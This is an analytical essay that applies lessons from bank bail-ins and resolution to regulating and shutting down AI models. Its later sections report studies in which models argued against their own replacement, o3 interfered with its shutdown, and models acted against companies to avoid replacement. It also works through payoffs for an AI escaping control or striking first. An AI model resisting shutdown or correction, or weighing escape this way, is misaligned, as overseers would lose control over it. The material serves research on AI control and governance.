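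According to Hirt (2026), in *Finanzmarktaufsicht*, FINMA judged a bail-in of UBS feasible the day after the committee vote and approved the bank's recovery plan, the first it had formally assessed since the takeover. AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026) adds that the bail-in would need extensive liquidity support from the state. FINMA also wants the legal power to sell the whole bank or break it up through several partial sales.

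FINMA had been similarly confident about Credit Suisse in 2022, so its approval alone is not enough to show that it would go through with a bail-in. It has since raised its standards. For example, it made UBS assume lower prices for assets sold in a crisis, and it concluded that an emergency plan like Credit Suisse's would not be enough. The wider choice of options may matter more, since in 2023 officials rejected the one procedure they had prepared.

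### Did investors believe the promise?

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found that large American banks' borrowing costs, adjusted for the risk of insolvency, rose by about 170% after Lehman. They compared the same banks at the same distance from insolvency before and after September 2008. To work out how much lenders expected to lose, they used the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bank defaults. If a bank looks just as likely to run out of capital as it did in 2006 but lenders charge far more, those lenders have probably become less confident of a rescue.

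Prices show a large change in lenders' expectations of a rescue much more clearly than they show how likely lenders still think one is. If lenders lose nothing in a rescue, the interest they charge for the risk is proportional to the chance that no rescue comes, so a 170% rise in that interest means the chance was multiplied by 2.7. If lenders had put the probability of a rescue at 70% before Lehman, the chance of no rescue rose from 30% to 81%, and the probability of a rescue fell to 19%. If they had started at 80%, it fell only to 46%. The paper's own model is more elaborate but has the same limitation.

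*Bail-in Expectations for European Banks* (Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro, 2016) examines how European banks' share prices and credit default swaps, which insure against default on their debt, moved around actual bail-ins and the passage of laws that made bail-ins possible. Bail-ins raised the cost of insuring other banks' debt and lowered their share prices, most of all after the Cyprus bail-in in March 2013. New legislation had much less effect.

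A weakness of this design is that a bail-in also reveals bad news about banks. When Cyprus forced losses on depositors, investors may have concluded that other banks were in worse shape than they had thought. Those banks' share prices would then have fallen even if investors had not changed their minds about whether governments would rescue banks. The weak response to new laws is more informative, because if investors had believed the laws, prices should have moved when parliaments passed them, unless markets had already expected the vote.

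The FSB's 2021 evaluation of the reforms as a whole found that large banks had much more capital, that the benefits of the reforms had exceeded the costs, and that the biggest banks' funding advantage had shrunk since the crisis but not disappeared. It also noted that governments were still supporting some failing banks. All three pieces of research suggest that the promise became more credible after 2008, but they are weak evidence of what investors believe now, because they either predate the decisions of March 2023 or don't isolate their effect.

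### Why the tools stayed on the shelf

Zhang's explanation is that living wills and Title II deal with one firm at a time, which works when only that firm is in trouble. In a panic, depositors at every similar bank wonder whether theirs is next, and closing one bank in an orderly way doesn't reassure them. He compares this to a neighbourhood on fire, where saving one house won't stop the blaze.

He supports this with examples from a century of American crises. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed all the banks and had regulators examine each one before it reopened, and Congress introduced deposit insurance that covered every member bank. In 2008 the Federal Reserve calmed markets by lending to whole groups of institutions, after help for single firms had not. In 2023 it again took the broad approach and offered loans to any eligible bank.

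Intervening in a single firm has worked when the trouble was confined to that firm. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its value in a month, and the New York Fed brought together its lenders. Fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund, wound it down, and recovered their money by the end of 1999. No public money was involved, so Zhang counts this as a successful targeted intervention.

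His second explanation is that officials won't try a new tool in the middle of a panic. In *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, a short version of the argument, Zhang writes that regulators "bail out first, rationalize later". Officials can't tell at first whether one bank is in trouble or all of them are. SVB looked unusual on paper, but every bank's bonds had fallen in value when interest rates rose. If an untested procedure failed, officials would have caused a crisis that a rescue would have prevented.

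A small chance of failure is enough to change the decision in the earlier worked example, where a rescue costs 50 and an orderly closure costs 40. Suppose a closure has a probability *p* of being botched, in which case it costs 200. Closing then costs 40 + 160*p* on average, which is more than 50 when *p* is above 6.25%, or one in sixteen. Few officials could be 94% sure that a procedure nobody had used would work over a weekend.

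The authorities reply that they could have resolved Credit Suisse. The FSB concluded in its review of the 2023 failures that preparations "had put authorities in a position to conduct" a single-point-of-entry resolution. According to the review, they preferred a merger because it offered immediate certainty, while a bail-in might have spread losses to other investors, customers might not have trusted the recapitalised bank, and the mechanics of converting the bonds carried risks.

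This is a better defense of the planning than of the threat. Better preparation could fix the problem if officials had been unable to use the procedure. But if they could have used it and still chose a sale with state support, bank managers who expect a similar choice next time have little reason to fear the procedure. Still, it isn't surprising that officials choose a merger when there is a willing buyer, and Santander's purchase of Banco Popular shows that a sale doesn't have to protect investors.

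Credit Suisse is also a strong case for Zhang's second explanation, since he regards it as trouble at one firm, which is what the tools are for. But he also says the American panic set off the run on the bank. Swiss officials couldn't know that weekend whether other European banks would follow, and they may have acted as if those banks were at risk too.

### Starting with smaller banks

Zhang wants regulators to get more practice at handling bank failures, so he would have Congress lower the Dodd–Frank threshold from $250 billion in assets to perhaps $25 billion. That would cover at least 85 bank holding companies, compared with 34 at a threshold of $100 billion. He thinks the threshold should be between $10 billion and $50 billion. American regulators have closed 373 banks with less than $10 billion since 2010 without special treatment, so closing another would prove nothing. Above $50 billion,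 a mistake would be so expensive that officials would be afraid to risk it.

The Federal Reserve's emergency lending is some evidence that practice helps. In the 2008 crisis, the Fed took nine months to set up six lending programmes. In 2020, using those as a template, it launched thirteen in two months, and some markets calmed down as soon as it announced them. But the Fed was building a reputation for generosity, which is easier to acquire than a reputation for closing banks because frightened banks want a central bank to lend.

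The bigger problem is that building a track record for the procedure could easily take several decades. Suppose officials begin with no idea how reliable it is and estimate its reliability with a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* uses without a failure, they put the chance that the next one fails at 1 in *n* + 2, so they need fifteen successes in a row to get below one in sixteen. By a rough count, only six American banks with more than $25 billion in assets failed between 2008 and 2023, all during the two crises, when officials are least willing to experiment. Non-bank firms would add a few more cases.

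Zhang admits that Congress is unlikely to lower the threshold. He sees no hope for Switzerland, which has no second large bank left on which to test its regime.

### Practising on AI models

The banking cases suggest several lessons for AI, but these are inferences because no government has yet sanctioned a widely used model for its own misconduct.

A regulator should first use the full procedure on a model that matters to its customers but isn't essential to them. Zhang's middle range is a good guide. A model that thousands of businesses use and could replace would be a better test than one that almost nobody uses. Withdrawing a little-used model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026, causes too little trouble to show what the regulator would do under pressure. If the widely used model had broken a rule, suspending it would also show developers that the regulator was prepared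 to disrupt paying customers.

Rehearsing a shutdown is much easier for AI models than for banks. Nobody can close a healthy bank for an afternoon as a test, because its depositors might not come back. A developer can switch a model off for an hour on a date its customers know in advance. If a regulator required a drill every month, it would learn each time which customers' substitutes didn't work. Developers also regularly retire old models for commercial reasons, and a regulator could ask them to record how long customers take to move and what breaks.

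Drills would show officials whether a shutdown works, which is the uncertain part of the calculation above. Developers would learn much less about whether the government would order one, because a planned hour without a model causes so little disruption, and only real sanctions can provide that evidence.

The time of day may matter too. In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a small bank with a large currency business, in the middle of the working day. Herstatt had received currency from other banks but hadn't paid for it in New York. Banks there responded by holding back payments until they were sure of being paid, and the closure disrupted payment systems in several countries. An order that stops AI agents while they are moving money or patients' records could leave other systems with similarly incomplete transactions, so a plan should say what time of day is safest to stop them.

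Officials should also be careful about who takes over the customers. Santander, UBS and JPMorgan Chase all grew by rescuing a competitor's customers, in JPMorgan's case by buying First Republic when it failed in May 2023. If a government stopped one leading AI model and everyone moved to the same rival, the government would next have to threaten a developer that was even harder to stop. Spreading the customers among several developers would be slower, but it would keep the threat credible.

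Smaller models can fall through a gap in the rules, as the Veneto banks did. The Kill Switch bill covers only systems above its thresholds for development cost and revenue. It would not cover a cheaper model that runs the appointment systems of most hospitals in one region. Officials would have no prepared procedure for shutting that model down, and the local disruption from a shutdown might be severe enough that they would leave it running. A threshold based on how much people depend on a model would catch more such cases.

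### When many models share a flaw

The procedures would probably fail if a flaw affected many models at once, partly because users of one stopped model couldn't move to others with the same fault (the "too many to fail" problem). In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model a large group of AI agents built on the same underlying model. They explain why spreading work over more agents doesn't help.

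Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day and more than thirty almost never do. If the failures all come from a flaw in the shared model, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is ten a day in both cases. Adding another 9,000 agents makes the rate of independent failures more predictable, but with a shared flaw, all the agents would still fail together on one day in 100.

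Nagaraj and Lee find that separating the agents limits how far a fault spreads between them, but that only preventing the fault or reducing dependence on the shared model lowers the risk of a simultaneous failure. They conclude that regulators should limit reliance on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk. For irreversible harm, the conclusion depends partly on the assumption that no review can catch the harmful action before it happens, which may be false where, for example, a person has to approve a large payment. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative.

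In 1933, 2008 and 2023 the government could stop a panic by backing every bank, because a central bank can create as much money as frightened depositors want to withdraw. That remedy is not available for AI, because no institution can create a sound AI model over a weekend. If the leading models all had the same dangerous flaw, officials could leave them running, the equivalent of a general bailout, or shut them all down and rely on older software and staff. Whether a shutdown was bearable would depend on how many users had kept those alternatives and whether their substitutes were really different from the models they replaced.

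## Whether the threat reaches the AI model itself

Threats against banks work by influencing managers, shareholders and lenders. A threat against an AI developer can influence its managers and investors in the same way. The largest difference between sanctions on banks and sanctions on AI is that the model may also make choices, and a penalty that hurts its developer may not matter to the model at all.

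### Acting through the developer

A sanction can work through the developer if the developer suffers a loss when the model misbehaves, can discover the misconduct, and can retrain or withdraw the model. This can work even if the model has no information about the threat. A fine or a forfeited deposit, rather than a shutdown, may be enough to make a developer test its models more carefully.

Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that penalties can improve a population of AI systems even when none of the systems responds to them. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that care less about people keep more resources for themselves and therefore spread faster. The caring variants survive only if somebody reliably sanctions the others. A sanction can be any loss, including being retired by the developer or losing customers. Similarly, dogs become gentler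 over generations when breeders never breed from aggressive animals, even though no dog learns the rule.

In an invented example, the number of misaligned systems would grow 10% a month if nobody interfered. Developers would have to withdraw more than 9.1% of them each month to reverse the growth. If developers detect a fifth of them and withdraw 30% of those, they withdraw only 6% of the total, and the number keeps growing. If they withdraw half of those they detect, they withdraw 10% of the total, and the number slowly falls. The probability that developers follow through on the threat therefore matters even if the threat never deters a system.

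The weak point in retiring AI systems that misbehave is detection. A developer that retires only the systems it catches will be left with the ones that hide their misconduct best. If monitoring finds 2% of the well-hidden systems each month, retiring them won't stop the rest from spreading. The developer also can't retire copies it doesn't control.

### Acting on the model's own choices

A threat can change a model's choices only if the model has goals that extend over time, knows about the threat, expects people to carry it out, and would lose something if they did.

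An agent working on a month-long project might have something at stake next week, while a chatbot that only answers the current question does not. Salib and Goldstein (2026) add in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the system must be able to anticipate what people will do. They think current systems already have much of this ability, since some can plan, work out what a person believes, and recognise that they are AI systems.

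A model can learn about a threat from its training data, its instructions or a web search. If a law passes after training ends, the model will learn of it only if somebody tells it or it looks the law up. This condition is probably the easiest to meet, because a regulator could require developers to put the rule in the model's instructions.

The model's expectations are harder to control. Its training data may include reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because users complained, and that the government let Fable 5 return after 19 days. It could infer from these stories that a valuable model won't stay shut down, just as bank creditors inferred from past rescues that the government wouldn't let a big bank fail. This is speculation, because nobody seems to have measured what models infer about the likelihood of sanctions.

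How much the model would lose depends on its goals. If its only goal is for somebody to cure a disease, it loses nothing when a better model with the same goal replaces it, and very little when one copy among thousands is deleted. It might lose a great deal if it is retrained, because the retrained model might no longer try to cure the disease.

### How models respond to shutdown and replacement

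Researchers have tested how models behave when they face replacement, though not whether the prospect makes them behave better.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026) describes models that went through supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers. The answers treated the AI's continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the AI is asked whether it is alive and says that it isn't alive biologically, then explains why its continued operation matters. In another version of the training, the answers left out this personal stake but still recommended keeping the system for practical reasons. The researchers then tested the models in 36 scenarios, in which a second AI talked to the model for up to eight turns and a third scored its self-preserving behaviour from 1 to 10. The training with the personal stake had the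 strongest effect. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own continuation, though it didn't refuse instructions or deceive anybody.

What a model seems to have at stake depends partly on its training. A developer could presumably make a model easier to threaten by training it to value its own survival, but that would also give it a reason to resist shutdown.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger test, in which 23 models each faced 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model faced every decision twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The figures were identical, so a consistent model should give the same advice both times. The researchers counted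 how often a model advised keeping the old system when it was that system but replacing it when it was the newcomer.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 61.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a fast version of xAI's Grok 4, but only 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The inconsistency was greatest when the newcomer was only slightly better. As the existing system, models cited switching costs that nobody had mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when they were the newcomer. When asked to judge two other systems, they mostly gave the same advice as they had in the newcomer's role, which suggests that the bias came mainly from the role of the system facing replacement.

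The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model was inconsistent 76.6% of the time. This fell to 67.9% when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. For a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering, the corresponding rates were 33.2%, 16.7% and 3.2%. But some reasoning models noticed that they were being tested, which may partly explain their low rates.

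Low rates don't always show good judgement. In a separate test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse test scores. Migliarini and colleagues also warn developers not to train models to do well on their test, because this would hide the problem without removing its cause. A model told to play the system in use may also simply be arguing that system's case, as a lawyer would. The researchers accept that their measure captures choices and not motives.

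Another group, Palisade Research, tested whether models would let people shut them down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of such tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. Critics whom Migliarini and colleagues cite think conflicting instructions may have confused the models. The drop from 79 to 7 supports them, because clear instructions removed most of the resistance. But Palisade also found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again, which confusion doesn't obviously explain.

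The most direct test of threats in prompts comes from the Wharton business school. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, had said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on five models, using 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions. It compared ordinary prompts with eight variations, running each question 25 times with each prompt. One variation was an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all of 100 trials. Others threatened to punch the model or promised it a trillion-dollar tip.

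Neither threats nor promises had a meaningful overall effect. On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the ordinary prompt were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two at the usual threshold. The shutdown email lowered two Gemini models' scores because they responded to the email instead of the question. The largest gain, about 10 percentage points, came from a story that combined a sick mother, a predecessor killed for careless work and a billion-dollar reward. The story helped one model on one set of questions.

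The Wharton test is weak evidence against deterrence. Sanctions are supposed to change what a system chooses to do, but the test measured what the models were able to do. Threatening a model won't help it solve a physics problem that is beyond its ability. The five models were also much less capable than current ones.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested the choices models make. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them send emails and read sensitive information. Some models learned that a newer version would replace them, and others that the company's plans conflicted with their goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. A chart in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a web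 summary of the study, shows problems when there was a threat to the model, a conflict of goals, or both, and none when there was neither.

The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. They hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to do it reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

In all these tests, the model either faced replacement because a better model was available or the company had changed its plans, or was asked to get an answer right. A test of deterrence would have to let the model gain something by breaking a rule. In some runs, the model would learn that it will be replaced if caught, in others that being caught has no consequences, and in others that it will be replaced whatever it does. If the threat works, the model should break the rule least often in the first kind of run. Researchers could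 then vary the stated chance of replacement to see how high it must be to deter the model. A model that recognised the test might still behave unusually well.

### When a threat provokes

The Anthropic study gives some support to the earlier objection that a threat of shutdown may lead an AI to strike first, just as lenders who expect a bail-in may withdraw their money beforehand. The objection can hold even when the AI could have avoided the sanction by behaving well.

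Suppose a model has already broken a minor rule. Being left alone is worth 100 to it, and being deleted is worth 0. Escaping human control would be worth 110, but an attempt has a 30% chance of success and failure means deletion, so trying is worth 33. If the model thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will discover the broken rule and delete it, waiting is worth 50, so it waits. If it thinks the chance is 80%, waiting is worth only 20, so it tries to escape. A more believable threat of deletion is better at preventing a first offence, but it gives a model that has already committed one more reason to try to escape.

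Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the problem is more fundamental, because a developer has reason to shut down a misaligned AI even if it has broken no rules. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If the AI already expects to be shut down, threatening to shut it down for misconduct adds "no marginal disincentive". Judges faced the same difficulty when theft was punished by hanging, because a thief had nothing more to lose by killing a witness.

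Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a game between humans and AIs. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI. Whatever the other side does, attacking gives the higher payoff, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that other assumptions could produce a different game.

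As with the earlier argument about striking first, the conclusion is weaker if good behaviour makes a shutdown less likely. Developers don't currently promise that it will, and they routinely retire models that have done nothing wrong.

### Milder sanctions and promised rewards

In the example of the broken rule, the model tried to escape because it expected deletion. If the penalty were a temporary suspension that left it with 60, waiting would be worth 68 even with an 80% chance of being caught, so the model would wait. Suspension deters the first offence less because it takes away 40 instead of 100, but it may be enough for minor offences. Officials could then reserve deletion for escape attempts.

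In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what American law should do if future AI systems deserve to count as persons, though they don't believe today's systems do. They conclude that the law could still require an off-switch, because reversibly suspending a system, with its weights and current state stored, resembles quarantine or detention before trial. They think permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They also argue that an AI that knows people can delete it at will may be less inclined to cooperate.

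Palisade's finding that models resisted more when they would never run again fits this argument, though the test was artificial. The argument is weaker if a suspension can last indefinitely, because an AI that doubts it will ever be restarted has as much reason to resist suspension as deletion. A reversible sanction therefore needs a believable review date, though an AI that is confident of a quick restart has little to fear from it.

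Developers could also reward good behaviour, and *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes doing so with wages. A modest wage would cost a developer far less than shutting down a popular model. But promises have the same commitment problem as threats, since a developer has a reason to promise a reward before the AI does the work and to keep the money afterwards.

Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument against simply giving AIs a right not to be deleted. In their game, the right makes an obedient AI better off at the expense of humans, because the two sides split the 5,000 that humans could have had by attacking. If the AI gets 1,500 and humans keep 3,500, both prefer this to fighting. But if attacking yields only 3,999, no split works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Humans would also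 be tempted to withdraw the right later, especially if they saw AI growing stronger and wanted to act while they still could.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computers they need, so that a violent takeover becomes a poor strategy. Rights would expand gradually as each side showed that it could be trusted. But the proposal makes these property rights inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. Officials could never take the weights or computers away, so they would lose most of the sanctions that the developer can impose today. This would reduce an AI's reason to obey as well as its reason to strike first.

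### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights without being human. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. A court could enforce a small bargain like this, but nobody could enforce a grand agreement not to fight, because the winner would control the courts.

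In the paper's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the trades continue until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring, so peace is then better than war for both sides, even though each trade is small.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trading is worth only 3,000, which is less than an attack is worth. For trading to be worth more in this example, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. Two sides that trade every day could easily meet that limit, but two that trade a few times a year probably could not.

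Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a first strike. Suppose trading forever is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI that expects humans to attack with probability *m* gets 6,000 × (1 − *m*) from trading and 5,000 × (1 − *m*) + 1,000 × *m* from attacking, so it prefers to trade as long as *m* is below 50%. If trade were worth 15,000, that threshold would rise to about 91%. Depositors similarly leave their money in a sound bank as long as they expect most others to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both peace and war are stable outcomes in their model. They suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to signal that humans mean to cooperate.

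The most useful part of the proposal for deterrence is that an AI with property can lose some of it. Courts could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business, as they can disbar a dishonest lawyer, and match the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would base penalties on how much an offence helped the AI gain power, because it might do no immediate harm. The AI's property would work like the money bank owners have at stake, though this comparison is an inference, not part of their argument.

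A wealthy AI may become too strong to punish. Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into weak systems that people can reliably control, very powerful ones that could defeat humanity with little loss to themselves, and those in between. They think rights make a difference only for the middle group. An AI in that group could use its rights to become very powerful, which Salib and Goldstein hope legal duties and better human defences will prevent. They class today's systems as weak because people can switch them off instantly. The attack on Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI took days to trace to its own agents, shows that people can't always do so in practice.

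They mention one defence that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, and they think it would do people only modest harm. That seems optimistic, since the largest technology companies have committed trillions of dollars to AI. An automatic response avoids the problem of officials losing their nerve, but if governments expected the device to cause an economic crisis, they might never build it, or might switch it off when they needed it most.

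Mohseni shows more precisely how bargaining fails as AI becomes more capable. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to this only if it would lose more than 20% of its output without their help. If it no longer needs them, they must be able to reduce its output by more than 20%. People who can destroy 30 units of output have enough leverage over an AI that produces 100 units, but not over one that produces 1,000. The conclusion depends on Mohseni's assumption that AI will become less dependent on people as it improves.

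Contracts may also stop working before then. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI so powerful that no third party can enforce an agreement with it. Salib and Goldstein's bargains and the fines both need courts that the AI has to obey.

### What cheaper shutdowns leave unchanged

AI equivalents of living wills, bridge companies and bail-in would raise the follow-through probability in the deterrence condition. They wouldn't increase what the model loses, and some would reduce it.

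Suppose a model could gain 20 by breaking a rule and has a 0.5 chance of being caught. The threat deters the model if its expected loss from breaking the rule is more than 20. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Follow-through probability | Loss to the model | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, and users have no substitute | 0.1 | 100 | 5 |
| Deletion, and users have a tested substitute | 0.7 | 100 | 35 |
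| Suspension with the weights kept, and users have a tested substitute | 0.9 | 30 | 13.5 |
| Deletion with a substitute, but the developer will soon retire the model anyway | 0.7 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Deletion with a substitute, but the model doesn't value its own operation | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of promised computing time, while the model keeps serving users | 0.9 | 50 | 22.5 |

In the second row, the tested substitute makes the threat of deletion effective, so the bank devices can help with a model that has a lot to lose. Keeping the weights makes officials more willing to act because they can correct a mistake, but the model in the third row loses so little that it still gains by breaking the rule. A deposit paid by the developer would not change any figure in the table, because the money doesn't belong to the model. The loss may be smaller still if the substitute is an older version of the same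 model. Qwen3 argued less for keeping the old system when the researchers described its replacement as a continuation of it.

In the last row, officials could take away something the AI values instead of shutting it down. This wouldn't interrupt anybody's work, so they would have little reason to hesitate. It requires an AI that wants computing time for its own purposes and a developer that has kept its promises so far. It also gives a possibly misaligned system more resources if it behaves.

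Shutdowns that cause little disruption can still protect people from a model that no threat would deter. Prison likewise keeps a violent offender off the streets even if the threat of it did not deter him. If hospitals can switch to another system within hours, officials can stop a dangerous model as soon as they discover what it is doing, whether or not it expected them to.
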